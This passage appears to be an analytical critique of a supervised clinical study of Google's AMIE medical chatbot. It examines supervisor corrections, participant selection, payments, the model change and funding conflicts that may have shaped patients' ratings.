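They also think that being watched made patients less likely to challenge AMIE, for instance with evidence they found online about their condition. They cite research showing that such material can make a language model's output less safe. A patient alone at home might insist that a website has already explained their rash, and might have a worse conversation than the Boston patients did.

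Being watched could also have lowered some ratings. Patients shared their screen with a physician who was not their own, which may have made them reluctant to type about alcohol or sex and doubtful that the chat was confidential. Without an observer, they might be more open, but they would also lose the reassurance that someone would notice a mistake. It is unclear whether they would trust the chatbot more or less.

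Patients talked with the supervising physician just before the survey, which probably raised the ratings. A patient who gave AMIE a high mark for explaining their condition may have been thinking partly of the physician's explanation. Brodeur and colleagues state the order of events but don't discuss how it may have affected the ratings. Researchers could test this in a future study by asking a random half of the patients for their ratings before the physician returns to the call.

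### How much did the supervisors correct?

The preprint reports three chats in which the supervisor added or corrected something, while Live Well News reports "as many as six" from the Lancet paper. That wording leaves open whether the one hallucination occurred in a chat where the supervisor also added information. The researchers may have counted again during peer review and included smaller remarks.

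Such rare corrections can't account for most of the good ratings. Even if all six patients would otherwise have answered a question unfavourably, the share of unfavourable answers would have been only about 7 percentage points higher (6 of the 89 patients who took the survey).

However, these counts don't include ordinary reassurance. Supervisors had instructions to address any concerns after each chat, so they presumably also talked with patients whose chats contained nothing to correct. A patient worried by one of AMIE's possible diagnoses could ask a physician about it within minutes. In ordinary care, they might wait up to five days for their appointment. One patient became anxious about a possible cancer even with a physician available, so such worry would probably be more common and last longer without one.

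The corrections also mattered for safety. In one chat described in the preprint, the supervisor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. An unsupervised patient would have left without that advice, and might still have rated AMIE well because they didn't know anything was missing.

### What would replace the supervisor?

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that live supervision takes a lot of resources, but suggest it could be a gold standard for overseeing what a chatbot tells patients. A clinic that couldn't spare a physician for every chat would need a less resource-intensive form of oversight, and patients' reactions would depend on which one it chose.

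The preprint describes several alternatives to supervision over a video call. A physician must rate each reply from Mo, the French insurer Alan's chatbot, within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact patients if a response is inappropriate or there is an immediate safety concern. Patients would probably feel less closely watched with either approach, since nobody would be on a video call with them.

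Google has also tested a version of AMIE, in simulated consultations, that takes the patient's history but gives its diagnoses only to an overseeing physician. That design would keep patients from reading about a possible cancer alone at home. But they would also lose the explanations that the Boston patients rated highly, and they might find a long interview less worthwhile if they learned nothing from it. According to Hits Radio, the researchers list how much oversight safe use requires as a question for future studies.

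### Who could take part, and who did?

The study required English, a portal account and a computer, so it selected people who were likely to get on well with a chatbot. Participants needed the computer for screen sharing, and Brodeur and colleagues say this requirement often kept people from taking part. Of the participants, 55% said they were extremely confident filling in medical forms on their own, and 46% gave themselves the highest possible scores for skill with technology.

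The participants were also young for a clinic where people over 60 make more than half of the urgent care visits. Only 39% gave their age as 50 or older. Even if the 10% who didn't state their age were all 50 or older, the share would still be below half.

The age difference alone probably didn't change the results very much. Its effect on a rating is roughly:

change in overall rating = change in older patients' share × gap between older and younger patients

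Among participants who gave their age, 43% were 50 or older. Suppose the true figure for the clinic is 65%, and older patients were 20 percentage points less likely to answer favourably than younger ones. In a sample with the clinic's usual ages, the share of favourable answers would then have been about 4 points lower. Even a 40-point gap would lower it by only about 9 points. The preprint doesn't give ratings by age, so the real gap is unknown.

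A bigger problem is that the patients all chose to take part. The completed chats covered only 7% of the clinic's urgent care visits, and Brodeur and colleagues don't say in the text how many patients were eligible, how many they invited or how many refused. If most of those invited said yes, we could learn a lot from the ratings about the clinic's eligible patients. If only one in ten did, the participants may have been mostly people who were already curious about AI.

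Brodeur and colleagues argue that the participants largely matched the clinic's urgent care population except in age, which suggests that the results apply more widely. The match in sex and race is reassuring, but people of the same age, sex and race can feel very differently about talking to a chatbot. The authors mention that participants may have been unusually engaged in their care, but only to explain why nearly all of them kept their appointments.

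The ratings also leave out people for whom the process failed. Twelve of the 114 patients who began a chat dropped out because of technical or protocol problems. At most eight of the 89 patients surveyed answered any GMCPQ question unfavourably. If all twelve dropouts had also answered unfavourably, the total would be up to 20 of 101, or about 20% instead of under 10%. Ordinary software that works on a phone would avoid some of these failures, but it would also reach people less comfortable with technology. Brodeur and colleagues think their figures understate the technical barriers because they had screened out anyone without a suitable device.

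### Which complaints and visits did the study leave out?

The hospital's ethics rules excluded pregnant patients, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints because they had not tested AMIE on them, even in simulations. Ratings might have been lower with patients who had mental health complaints, since a clumsy reply to someone in distress can do more harm than one about a sore knee. But patients might prefer a chatbot for subjects they find embarrassing. Brodeur and colleagues cite a study in which patients were especially drawn to a chatbot for administrative or sensitive tasks.

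An ordinary service couldn't fully avoid these subjects by screening, since two Boston patients brought them up despite it.

According to the copy of the registration on Syfrah, another website that lists clinical trials, the study also excluded follow-up visits and patients' first visits to a new clinic. Excluding first visits may have made AMIE look less useful to clinicians than it could be. A clinician meeting a new patient may have little or no medical record to read, so a detailed history would save more work. At a follow-up visit, though, the clinician already knows the problem and might find such a history tedious.

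### The payment and the change of model

Patients received $25 for the chat, an amount later raised to $50. The money may have led some of them to give higher ratings, and it gave them a reason to finish. In ordinary care, a patient who got bored or annoyed would have less reason to continue.

The higher payment may also have made the sample more typical by attracting people with little interest in AI. If so, the later patients would be better evidence of how ordinary patients react, even if their ratings were lower.

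Clinicians may have been paid as well. Their information sheet mentioned compensation, though the preprint doesn't give an amount. Payment could have encouraged them to return surveys, but they returned only 60 of 98.

AMIE also switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Flash halfway through the study. Faster replies probably pleased patients, but a weaker model might have asked poorer questions or written worse summaries. Brodeur and colleagues don't report ratings separately for the two models.

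Publishing the two sets of ratings would be useful, but it wouldn't settle which model people preferred. The payment rose at around the same time, and by then the supervisors had more practice in helping patients log in. Any of these changes could explain a difference. With only about 45 patients rating each model and around 80% of answers favourable, chance alone could also easily produce a gap of up to 17 percentage points.

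For ordinary care, the Flash half is probably the better guide, because a clinic would not want to keep patients waiting for replies.

### Google's interest in the result

Brodeur and colleagues disclose that Alphabet paid for the study and that the authors it employs may own its stock. They also disclose that Adam Rodman, a physician at the Boston hospital and one of the five people who led the study, was a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study period.

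The funding is unlikely to have directly affected patients' survey answers, but it could more easily have influenced which questions the team asked and which answers it discussed. The team registered its main outcomes in advance, which makes it harder to swap a disappointing outcome for a better one. But as the preprint describes them, those outcomes include the experience surveys as a whole, so the team could still choose which of the dozens of answers to report. The unreported answers include whether patients found the chat helpful and whether the visit felt more efficient. Nothing suggests that the team hid bad results, and it could easily remove the doubt by publishing all the answers.

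At least one supervisor was probably also an author of the study, since the supervisors and clinical evaluators overlapped and all the evaluators appear to be authors. Some patients may therefore have rated AMIE just after talking with a physician who had helped run the study. A friendly supervisor who believed in the project could have improved those ratings without meaning to.

The preprint doesn't name the treating clinicians, so it is unclear whether any of them were also authors. Several authors are physicians at the same hospital. Any overlap could matter because a few attendings handled so many of the visits. If two of the clinicians were authors and each saw an average number of study patients, they would have seen about 11 patients between them and could have completed up to a quarter of the 44 surveys.

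Outside researchers can't easily repeat the study. Google is not releasing AMIE's code or prompts, mainly because of the risks of unmonitored medical use. The Gemini models are available, so another team could build a similar chatbot, but it would need Google's help to test AMIE itself. Tzortziou Brown, the president of the Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the NHS needs larger, independent studies comparing such tools with current care before it introduces them. Google's planned trial with Included Health would make that comparison but would not be independent.
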